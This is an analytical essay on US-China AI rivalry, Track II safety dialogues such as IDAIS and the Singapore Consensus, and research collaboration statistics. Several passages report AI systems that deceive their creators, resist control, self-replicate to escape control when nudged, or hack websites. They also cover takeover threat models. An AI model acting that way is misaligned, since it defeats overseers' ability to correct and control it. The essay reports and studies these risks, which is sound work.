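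In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain that might hold without outside enforcement. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. They find that when the rewards of supremacy are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. This qualifies the Lawfare argument, because a close race can make a truce harder to keep even though it makes one more valuable.

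The United States is several months ahead of China and has far more computing power. By the reasoning of Goldstein and Salib's footrace, that lead also gives it less reason to accept their proposed truce than it would have if the two countries were level. It might still prefer to negotiate now, while it has something to offer, rather than wait until China has caught up and the temptation to break away is stronger.

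A government may also decide that it can't rely on either victory or a truce. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to avoid a strategic disaster however AGI arrives. They would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. If that worked, coming second would be less damaging, which would reduce the pressure to take risks to come first.

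## What do safety researchers who work with Chinese colleagues think?

A few dozen scientists, former officials and organisers have spent years discussing the dangers of advanced AI with Chinese colleagues. Most who have taken a public position want both countries to accept common limits, and some think the race itself makes AI more dangerous. Other people who know China well think talks are worthwhile but don't expect either government to slow down soon. Their testimony matters most for premise 5, which rules out an agreement, because they have met people who would help write one and carry it out.

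### What they say about racing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues against racing. Jin (2025) reported in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First* that Russell, speaking at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, hoped for less of the "arms race mentality where everyone is trying to be the first" to build superintelligent machines, so that developers could concentrate on keeping control of their systems. He said that AI people can trust to act safely in the long run is "the only technology that has value".

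If Russell is right, a country gains nothing by winning the race with an AI it cannot control, which undermines premise 1. An advocate of racing could accept this and reply that American developers are more likely than Chinese ones to keep control. Russell's remark also does not address what one country should do if the other keeps going, which is the situation the "but China" argument is about. In 2023 he and Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause for six months, so they were not asking the United States to stop alone.

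Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argues for cooperation because the danger is shared. After meeting Chinese scientists in Beijing in 2024, he said that to avoid catastrophe "the leading countries in AI need to collaborate" on understanding and reducing the risks, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement by the safety research group FAR.AI. He is also wary of the Chinese state. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer interview about his 2026 report on AI safety, he showed how far protection lags behind danger by citing cyberattacks in which a group allegedly sponsored by China had used Anthropic's coding agent. Such attacks don't rule out cooperation, because a government that sponsors them can still want to prevent an AI that nobody controls.

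Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and later won a Nobel Prize, based his speech at the Shanghai conference on that distinction. He argued that countries have opposed interests on issues such as cyberattacks, but no country wants AI to take over, so they can work together to prevent it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to prevent nuclear war. Concordia AI reported that he also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during the visit. His argument relies on both governments taking the danger seriously, because a country that thinks catastrophe unlikely may still prefer to race.

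The Chinese scientists say less in public about the race. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University has warned that people may find it hard to control AI that is smarter than they are. In Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he adds that people everywhere can live better if governments implement safety rules well, and he recommends Shanghai as a centre for that work. Officials in Shanghai are unlikely to object to these views, but Yao went further in 2023, when he joined Russell, Bengio and others in asking governments to "rein in reckless competition", in a statement that CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces.

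Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory objects to haste, but his principle that safety should keep pace with capability would allow a race as long as safety kept up. It would also require developers to slow down whenever safety fell behind, which most companies have not promised to do.

Two of the people who organise these contacts, Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, also signed the 2023 statement on reckless competition. They have a professional interest in dialogue, but they also know better than most outsiders which Chinese experts take part and what those experts are willing to sign.

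### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best record of what Chinese and Western scientists can agree on comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Russell, Bengio, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, convened the first meeting in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS. Each of the five meetings ended with a joint statement:

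| Meeting | Dangers the signatories stressed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxfordshire, October 2023 | Terrorist misuse; AI that escapes human control | An international process for coordination; limits on reckless competition |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | A ban on developing such systems |
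| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control or malicious use of AI that surpasses human intelligence | Emergency agreements; proof of safety from developers; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that already deceives people and resists control | Compulsory testing and monitoring; red lines that countries can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by small groups | Legal thresholds for testing and delay; restricted access; screening of DNA orders |

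The first meeting was mostly Western, with only four of about 20 signatories working at Chinese institutions. Five months later in Beijing, about half of the roughly 25 signatories came from China, including Fu Ying, the former deputy foreign minister; Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research; and Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (now called Z.ai). The full lists are in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. In Shanghai, 15 of the 32 signatories were from China, including a co-founder of the AI company StepFun and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank.

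Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI or Google signed any of the first four statements, and neither did any serving American official. The only signatory from Anthropic was Sam Bowman, a researcher who signed in Venice and Shanghai. The Chinese signatories have closer ties to their government than the Western ones have to Washington, so their signatures are probably better evidence of what Beijing would tolerate than the Western signatures are of American policy.

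#### From bans to proof

The scientists' demands changed a lot between 2024 and 2026. In Beijing, they wanted governments to ban whole kinds of AI. They presented these "red lines" to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic. But under a ban, each country would need a way to know whether the other was complying.

Six months later, in Venice, they tried to answer that question. They called AI safety a "global public good" and said states should cooperate on it separately from their other disputes. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* says governments could enforce this by making access to their markets depend on meeting global standards. The signatories also asked for research on verification, so that states could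 trust each other's safety claims. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says many experts believed that AI matching or surpassing human intelligence would arrive "imminently". About a dozen people from Chinese institutions signed the statement, so at least some Chinese researchers were thinking about such AI well before Chinese companies discussed it openly.

The Shanghai statement was the first to start from the behaviour of existing systems. Its signatories cited cases in which AI had undermined its creators' efforts to control it. They called for compulsory evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Zhou's laboratory helped host the meeting, and two of its researchers signed.

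#### A common enemy

The London meeting, held at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, was about people misusing AI. The scientists predicted that groups with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of a state within a year, and that some damage was already likely. Biological misuse would follow more slowly. They gave "the US and China in particular" a special responsibility for coordination. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the whole text, which contains the most practical programme of the five:

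- Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested and its release delayed. A legal compact would fix these levels, because the signatories did not think voluntary commitments were enough.
- Developers would give trusted defenders early access to a model so that they could repair flaws before everyone else got it. They would check the identity of people who use the most dangerous models.
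- Countries would share warnings about attacks and screen orders for synthetic DNA.
- Developers of open-weight models would filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, one of the few safeguards that might survive release.

In Shanghai the scientists wanted an international body, but in London they asked the leading AI countries to build their own capacity for testing. This needs much less trust, since no country has to let in another's inspectors. It would also do less to reassure a rival, who couldn't check the results. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, appears in the London statement only as a warning near the end. The scientists seem to have judged that governments would act first on a danger that was already emerging.

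The prediction held up well. Within five months, as the congressional committees found, Zhipu had an open-weight model that could build complete cyberattacks.

The scientists treat "non-state actors" as a common enemy, but a footnote defines the term differently in English and Chinese. In English, it includes criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities". The official Chinese translation defines it as actors without government authorisation, so a private group that hacks for a government could count as a non-state actor in English but not in Chinese. American and Chinese officials accuse each other of that kind of hacking, and the scientists found common ground partly by leaving it out. The translation also changes "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a mistake, but it is surprising because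 the scientists ask the two governments to negotiate precise thresholds in the same document.

### What Will Knight saw in Beijing

Will Knight, a senior writer at WIRED, attended an AI conference in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district in June 2026. He wrote about it in *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too* and discussed the trip on a WIRED podcast that summer. He had noticed more safety research coming out of China over the previous six months to a year, and he found safety was one of the conference's main themes. People also brought it up when he visited laboratories and companies.

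The headline suggests more alarm about an AI takeover than Knight describes. Chinese researchers told him they were worried about hackers misusing agents and about agents running amok. Some were thinking of financial trading, where fast, opaque systems might set off a crash. Knight himself was less concerned about an AI takeover than about a financial crash or a hacking spree that caused an international incident. Stephen Casper, an American computer scientist who spoke at the conference, told him almost everyone in AI could agree that the field "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment".

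Knight reported that people in China feel they are competing with the United States, and under pressure from it, but do not think they have to beat it to succeed. They also seemed less excited about AGI than Americans, and more interested in making agents reliable enough to be useful. He therefore saw little conflict in China between safety and growth, since an agent that misbehaves is a bad product.

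Commercial pressure reduces only some dangers. Customers will punish a company whose agent deletes their files, but they can't punish it for running an untested model inside its own laboratory. A country that cares about safety for commercial reasons might still race, and guard only against the failures that customers notice.

Knight also visited a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who studies whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers, look for resources and adapt to escape control. With a little nudging, the models did so. The professor wants to work with American researchers to prevent it. Another researcher, who works on AI and cybersecurity, told Knight that restrictions keep Americans from collaborating with him. He had built a test of models' hacking abilities and invited American companies to take part, but they were unsure how they could. Here the obstacle was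 on the American side, although American companies have good reason to hesitate before helping a foreign laboratory measure how well their models hack.

Conversations at a safety-themed conference are a poor sample of Chinese opinion, and Knight presented his comparison of the two countries as his own impression. But he reported in person, and he interviewed people from working laboratories as well as conference speakers.

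### Agreement on research

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 14 rounds of a Track II dialogue on AI in war and national security since October 2019. The dialogue has run longer than IDAIS. Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, described its early work in a joint essay in 2020. They discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how the laws of war should apply to them. Participants later produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which is modest but useful because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security.

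A 2026 essay published by Tsinghua University's centre argues that both governments must move quickly for their renewed official dialogue to succeed. It describes as encouraging that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both discussed AGI in public and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Both men's companies are also trying to build ever more capable models, so their remarks show that they know about the dangers but not that they would stop development because of them.

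Singapore, which has good relations with both powers, has brought together a much larger group at two scientific exchanges on AI safety, in April 2025 and May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee are from China: Yao, Zhou, Zhang Ya-Qin, the State Council adviser Xue Lan, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The contributors include staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are absent. Government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea also took part, but the American government did not.

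The contributors agreed on four areas of research: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. They added the fourth in 2026 because misuse was growing. They noted that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which people may struggle to check, and asked for ways to verify this oversight. A companion report lists ten principles for managing AI agents, including the ability to interrupt them.

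They did not agree that anyone should slow down. Casper and Mindermann describe the document as a scientific consensus on research, not a policy. They argue that rival countries have a mutual interest in most research on managing risks, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. But they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. This seriously limits what joint research can do about racing, because if companies already neglect precautions they know how to take, a race gives them a reason to neglect new ones too.

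Chinese experts have also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. The countries at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit commissioned it to summarise the evidence. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of that edition's advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had full control over the content. The newsletter post *Disappointed But Not Surprised* lists China among the report's backers and criticises the United States for refusing to join them. Backing a scientific summary commits a government to very little, so China's support is weak evidence that it would accept limits. But the American refusal makes it harder to argue that China is the country unwilling to talk about safety.

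### Talks without a truce

Some of the people who know China best accept that the race will continue. A few days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy in Joe Biden's White House, and Matt Sheehan, whose research on Chinese regulation appears earlier, published *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026). They argue that neither country is ready to slow down but that the two still have plenty to discuss. They accept something close to premise 5 for now, but reject the conclusion many people draw from it, that talking is pointless.

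Three Americans took this approach in the spring of 2026. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe travelling to China about two weeks before President Trump met Xi Jinping there. They went as researchers and policy practitioners, with no government role, to make what they call "the American case" on loss of control, and they came back in favour of collaboration. In their account, Americans were doing the persuading. If Chinese officials still need persuading, then scientists in the two countries are much closer to agreement than their governments are.

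Others combine cooperation with measures that China resents. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025. A few months earlier, he had written a strategy with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that relied on the threat of sabotage to deter any country from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence. It also called for keeping chips from dangerous users and making more of them in America. Amodei likewise wants both export controls and coordination with China. These aims are compatible, as the United States and the Soviet Union showed when they negotiated over nuclear weapons while keeping technology from each other. But chip controls may make the rivalry more hostile, which raises the risk of disaster in the *Racing to the Precipice* model. Chinese commentators have also read the combination of cooperation and controls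 as an attempt to hold their country back.

Jordan Schneider, founder of the China newsletter ChinaTalk, discussed the rivalry on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast whose title places the real race in compute instead of models. If that is right, Washington could keep its advantage in chips and still negotiate over how companies test their models. But China would have to accept a deal that left it permanently behind in computing power, and its experts have already complained about much less.

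There are also outright sceptics. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who declared that China had caught up after the release of Kimi K3, argued against global governance of AI in a June 2026 conversation for NonZero (2026). Daniel Remler, who led AI policy in the State Department's technology envoy's office before joining the think tank CNAS, treats China's advanced AI as a national security risk in its own right in *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026). The IDAIS scientists use "red lines" to mean limits both countries should respect.

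Sceptics can point out that scientists' shared fears may not reflect their governments' interests. In 1955, a physicist in Moscow and one in Washington could agree about fallout while their countries built thousands of warheads. The same history also supports the case for cooperation, because scientists who had met for years at unofficial conferences helped make later arms control treaties possible. But those treaties came after both countries had built enormous arsenals, and if AI becomes uncontrollable within a few years, as some people expect, there may not be that much time.

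### How much weight the testimony can carry

Thompson summarizes an argument he often hears: America must slow down, it can't unless China does, and China won't. The scientists' testimony bears only indirectly on the last step. Dozens of people in the dialogues are counterexamples to the claim that nobody in China worries about losing control of AI. But their testimony cannot show that China would slow down, because the people who signed the statements don't make that decision.

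The forums are also less independent than they look, because the five IDAIS statements, two consensus documents and the international report come from one network of experts. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin have signed all five IDAIS statements. Eight of the 14 people on the Singapore steering committee had already signed at least one of those statements, and Bengio also chairs the international report.

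Participants also choose to join, and people who think such talks are useless mostly don't take part. Some visitors go with a conclusion in mind. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode based on two weeks in China in July 2026, describe it as an attempt to dismantle the "but China" argument "with evidence rather than sentiment". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, did something similar with official statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is, as its title indicates, a collection of encouraging ones, including Xi's call that summer to "forestall loss of control". Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted the conversation with Schneider, instead pointed to a speech in which Xi set out a plan to make China the world's top provider of AI.

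Neither Thompson's dozen experts nor a poll of former officials and Track II experts shows what share of the safety researchers who work with Chinese colleagues would favour a joint slowdown, chip controls or both. Thompson's group is not a proper survey, and the poll measures opinion among people who conduct dialogues. A proper survey of safety researchers would be better evidence than any number of joint statements.

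The political limits on Chinese participants are harder to allow for. Logogram argued that prominent Chinese figures rarely contradict the Party but have some freedom where it has not settled its view. It has not settled its view on loss of control, so their warnings about that may well be sincere. The race is more politically sensitive. Russell could criticise everyone who was trying to be first, even in Shanghai, but a Chinese scientist who thought Beijing's own plans reckless would have strong reasons not to tell a foreign journalist. One who thought China should win whatever the consequences would gain nothing by announcing that at an international dialogue. We can therefore infer very little from the silence of people like Yao about China's own part in the race.

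The signatories' companies are a better test. Zhang Peng signed the call in Beijing for a ban on AI that can improve itself autonomously or conduct cyberattacks, and Tang Jie signed the Venice statement that built on it. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), by November 2026 their company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". It had already released the weights of a model that can build complete cyberattacks, though it first held them back for two weeks to improve the safeguards, a shorter version of the delay the London scientists asked for. Self-training under close human supervision might also technically comply with the red line. Still, anyone who took the 2024 signature as a promise would have been disappointed. American companies have done no better, since the first model with such hacking abilities came from Anthropic, whose researcher Bowman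 had signed in Venice.

Competition explains part of the gap between signing and acting, but Chinese developers may also expect a different future from the one the statements describe. jacquesthibs has the impression that they have started to take AGI seriously, but not AI far beyond human ability. Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk Americans were debating, and thought developers might need to speed up to get to that point. He saw the American warnings as a sign of how far China had to go. Neither he nor Tencent's scientist is listed as an IDAIS signatory, and they probably represent the industry better than the people who are.

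But the participants know things firsthand that most of their critics don't. They know whether a Chinese colleague brings up loss of control in private or only on the record, and they can tell a researcher who has worked on the problem from one who has only learned the vocabulary. Some of the Chinese experts also have access to China's leaders that no American visitor could get. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at the Shanghai conference three months later that self-improving AI could escape control.

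In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down AI development. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk yet in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Scientists had been giving similar warnings in Beijing for more than two years, and those warnings may have helped make the idea respectable, although nobody has shown that they did.

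## How much do American and Chinese researchers work together on safety?

American researchers write more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, but most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The joint work consists mostly of academic papers, shared definitions and surveys of the evidence, and frontier AI companies play a small part in it. This is some evidence against premise 5, since people who already work together could help design an agreement. But a mutual slowdown might need joint testing, which goes well beyond this work.

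### Counting the papers

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tracked foreign co-authorship of American safety papers by year. China overtook Britain as the largest partner in 2017 and stayed ahead through 2022, the year the chip controls began and OpenAI released ChatGPT. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. A paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts once for China and once for Britain, so the national shares can add up to more than the share of American papers with any foreign co-author.

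The data come from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University. The Emerging Technology Observatory defines safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use, with few harmful side effects. It sorts papers in four steps:

1. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand as safety research or not.
2. They wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, to predict those labels. They kept a rule only if at least 74 percent of the articles it picked out really were about safety.
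3. They used the rules to label a much larger set of articles, and trained a classifier on the result.
4. They ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in their database.

The definition is deliberately broad, covering bias, explainability and robustness, so a paper about a car's camera misreading a dirty road sign could count. Robert Bosch, the German car-parts maker, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, while OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are not. But the definition excludes research agendas, and policy papers are unlikely to qualify. The Singapore Consensus, one of the best-known joint documents on AI safety, would probably not count.

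The newest totals from the Emerging Technology Observatory cover 2019 to 2024. They include every safety article with at least one author in the country, whether or not anyone abroad took part:

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 |
| Britain | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |

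China is such a large partner because it produces so much safety research, more than Germany and Britain combined. Its output also grew much faster than America's. The work seems substantive. About 14 percent of Chinese safety articles were highly cited, almost the same share as for American ones, and Tsinghua University had more highly cited safety articles than any other institution. Citations are an imperfect guide to quality, though, because researchers tend to cite their compatriots.

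The totals are a poor guide to change over time. In Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, Americans contributed to 58 percent of the most cited safety articles. The figure was 44 percent in the next release, *Still a drop in the bucket*, and is now 30 percent. This may not reflect a real decline in American research, because the second release implied about 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, more than the new total for 2019 to 2024. Replacing 2018 with 2024, a busier year, should have raised the total. The likely explanation is a change in the underlying database, which the documentation for the Observatory's *Country Activity Tracker* dates to October 2025.

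### A large partner with a small share

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Safety makes up about 2 percent of AI research. If it made up the same share of joint papers, they would have written around 900 joint safety papers in that decade, under the broad definition. The true number could be well above or below that.

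China publishes so much AI research that it will appear on many joint papers whatever its researchers' preferences, so being America's largest partner doesn't show that the two countries are especially close. China is also the strongest partner of Britain and the European Union, according to data announced in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025). *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that the United States and China collaborate less than expected, and that this shortfall became more significant between 2000 and 2021. Over the same period, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China.

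China's rank also depends on what counts as safety. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examines research on AI bias, in which American researchers wrote 29 papers with British colleagues, 17 with Canadians, 14 with Germans and 13 with Chinese. Those 13 papers are about 3 percent of the 389 American papers on bias but more than a fifth of China's 60, so China would lose a much larger share of its bias research than the US would if the collaboration ended.

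Chinese researchers usually lead the joint work. According to *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023), a Chinese researcher has been first author on more than 75 percent of joint AI papers since 2018. The first author of a computer science paper has usually done most of the work, so the typical joint paper doesn't fit very well with the common fear that Americans do the research and Chinese partners collect the results. But author order doesn't show who learned more from working together.

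WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* gives more recent figures. Will Knight analysed the papers at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, and found that 141 of 5,290 in 2025 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. Knight calls this fairly constant. The joint share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. Knight had OpenAI's coding model write the script that searched for institutions, and he checked as many results as he could by hand. He counted papers on every subject, so his figures don't show how many were about safety.

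Joint US-Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but growth had almost stopped by the end of that period. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the share of machine-learning research involving international collaboration fell from 2020 to 2024, and links the decline to less work between the United States and China. Collaboration between the two countries has probably failed to keep pace with the field rather than collapsed.

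### What co-authorship misses and overstates

These counts classify people by employer. A Chinese citizen doing a doctorate at Berkeley counts as American, so a paper she writes with her American supervisor counts as purely American. If she then takes a job in Beijing, the papers they write together start to count as joint. Many Chinese-born researchers have studied in the United States, and a NeurIPS spokesperson told WIRED that students and advisers often keep working together long after the student has left.

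Counts of "international" papers can overstate collaboration because a researcher with posts in both countries can produce one alone. Papers from company laboratories are also hard to classify. Microsoft opened a research institute in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical to train. A paper by Microsoft staff in Beijing and Seattle could count as a collaboration between two countries or within one company, depending on what the reader wants to know.

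Researchers in each country also build on the other's models without meeting. At NeurIPS in 2025, Meta's Llama models were central to 106 papers with Chinese authors, and Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with American authors. Jeffrey Ding told WIRED that the two countries' AI ecosystems are "inextricably enmeshed". This exchange is durable because it needs no agreement between the two sides, but for the same reason it builds little trust.

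Some safety knowledge spreads in the same way. A China Media Project researcher spent nine days visiting Chinese AI companies in spring 2026 and described the trip in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. A developer who trained agents at one company said the hardest problem was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework and had also drawn on the work of METR, an American evaluator. This use of METR's work wouldn't appear in a database of joint papers, but it may have made a real product safer. Interest in safety was uneven, though, and the researcher also heard technicians at Moonshot call safety research "overrated".

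### What the joint work consists of

Much joint technical research looks like ordinary academic work. One example is the 2023 paper *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, which Bucknall and colleagues cite to support the point that test results can mislead. Most of its nine authors, including Kun Zhou, worked at Renmin University in Beijing, and Jiawei Han worked at the University of Illinois. They trained small language models on data that included questions from well-known tests. The models' scores rose so much that they could outscore far larger models, but they got worse at some other tests. Evaluators in both countries need to know this, because a safety test is of little use once it has leaked into a model's training data. The study didn't require access to any company's secrets, which is probably one reason the collaboration was easy.

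American and Chinese researchers also work together on terminology. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It prints American and Chinese definitions side by side, so readers can see what the other country means by a term without having to adopt its definition. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), a runner-up in an essay contest, Yaqi Li calls the glossary more precise than anything the American government has produced on AI terminology. Li adds that there is no procedure for bringing its definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency.

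Some joint projects study cooperation itself. In March 2025, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a study of AI safety as a global public good. Carnegie and Concordia had already worked on how international scientific assessments of AI risk might develop. The largest of those assessments is the international report by Bengio and colleagues. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in its interim edition in May 2024, before the US government withdrew its support.

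Even research on cooperation can be one-sided. Bucknall and colleagues' paper on what rivals can safely do together has 22 authors, who work at institutions in Britain, the United States, Canada and France. None works at a Chinese institution. The paper may be right, but a Chinese government reader would have some reason to see it as a Western proposal.

#### The meeting at Fudan University

On 10 March 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which supports the IDAIS meetings, held a workshop with Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai. The other organisers were Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance and a centre for AI and politics at Tongji University, according to the Center's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026). In the same source, Zhong (2026) reports that nearly 20 people attended, including scholars from Zhejiang University and the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science,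 and someone from a not yet publicly announced start-up that evaluates AI models. Li writes that they compared how each country regulates frontier AI and discussed international coordination.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties state common goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The Fudan workshop, an afternoon's discussion among 20 people, was at most a step towards coordination, and very different from two laboratories testing a model together. Such meetings still matter because researchers are more likely to propose joint experiments to people they have met.

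Li, who has worked at the Fudan centre that helped organise the workshop, cites it as evidence that research cooperation on AI governance "intensified" under the second Trump administration while official cooperation broke down. He argues that research cooperation survived because private foundations fund it, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. That is a good explanation of why the dialogues continued, but the claim that they intensified has less support, because Li lists meetings and documents without comparing their number with earlier years.

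### Barriers on both sides

American researchers were already debating collaboration with China in 2019, mainly because of possible military uses of their work. The Christian Science Monitor's *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China* quoted Ding, then at Oxford, as saying that debate over AI ethics was "completely off limits" for scientists in China. The growth of Chinese safety research since then suggests that this obstacle has become smaller, but most of the others have grown.

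Academics usually have to do some checks before working with a co-author in a rival country. Bucknall and colleagues describe guidance that asks researchers to consider whether their results could be misused and whether the partner has military links. It may also ask them to look up the partner on sanctions lists and check the US government's list of export-controlled items, which includes some encryption software. They point out that few of these checks deal with the details of a particular technology. For example, a study of biased hiring software and a test of how well models hack both count as "AI safety", but only the second could help an attacker. Journals and conferences have to follow sanctions too. In May 2019 the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers because of American export restrictions, but lifted the ban within days.

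**Visas and travel.** In May 2020 President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but by August Trump talked of admitting 600,000 of them. Such reversals make it risky for students to plan a five-year doctorate in America. China also discourages its leading AI researchers, whose participation in safety work would matter most, from visiting the United States.

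The two governments are also competing for these researchers, and a government that treats them as a strategic asset will hesitate to let them travel. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, finds that the United States and China are extending their lead over other countries in producing and attracting top AI researchers.

**Access to models.** Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere whose majority owners are in China. Even so, a China Media Project researcher met technicians at Chinese companies who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build their own models. The ban may hinder open research more than private use, because a scientist who publishes a test of Claude has to explain how she got access to it. A US order in 2026 restricted foreign nationals'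 access to Anthropic's strongest models. Because the order is based on nationality, it could affect a Chinese doctoral student in California as well as one in Beijing.

Washington has restricted Chinese models too. Around the start of November 2026, it ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems and stop buying them, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The order applies to government computers, so university researchers can still download and study DeepSeek's models.

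Li wants Congress to make sure that research funding doesn't depend on avoiding Chinese partners. Private foundations can pay for a dialogue or a glossary, but joint experiments on frontier models would cost far more. Several Chinese AI safety institutions also have direct government ties, so Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or the government's. Li proposes that these institutions publish their methods and let outsiders review how they are run.

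The available counts show what happened to collaboration after some of these barriers went up:

| Date | Barrier | What happened to joint work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | US visa ban on researchers with military links | Joint AI papers grew by 2 to 3 percent in 2021, the slowest rate since 2010 |
| October 2022 | US chip controls | The international share of machine-learning research was lower in 2024 than in 2020 |
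| Early 2025 | Chinese advice against travel to the US | Joint NeurIPS papers rose from 134 to 141, but their share slipped |
| September 2025 | Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies | Unknown; authors had submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers in May |
| 2026 | US orders on access to Anthropic's models and on DeepSeek | Too early to tell |

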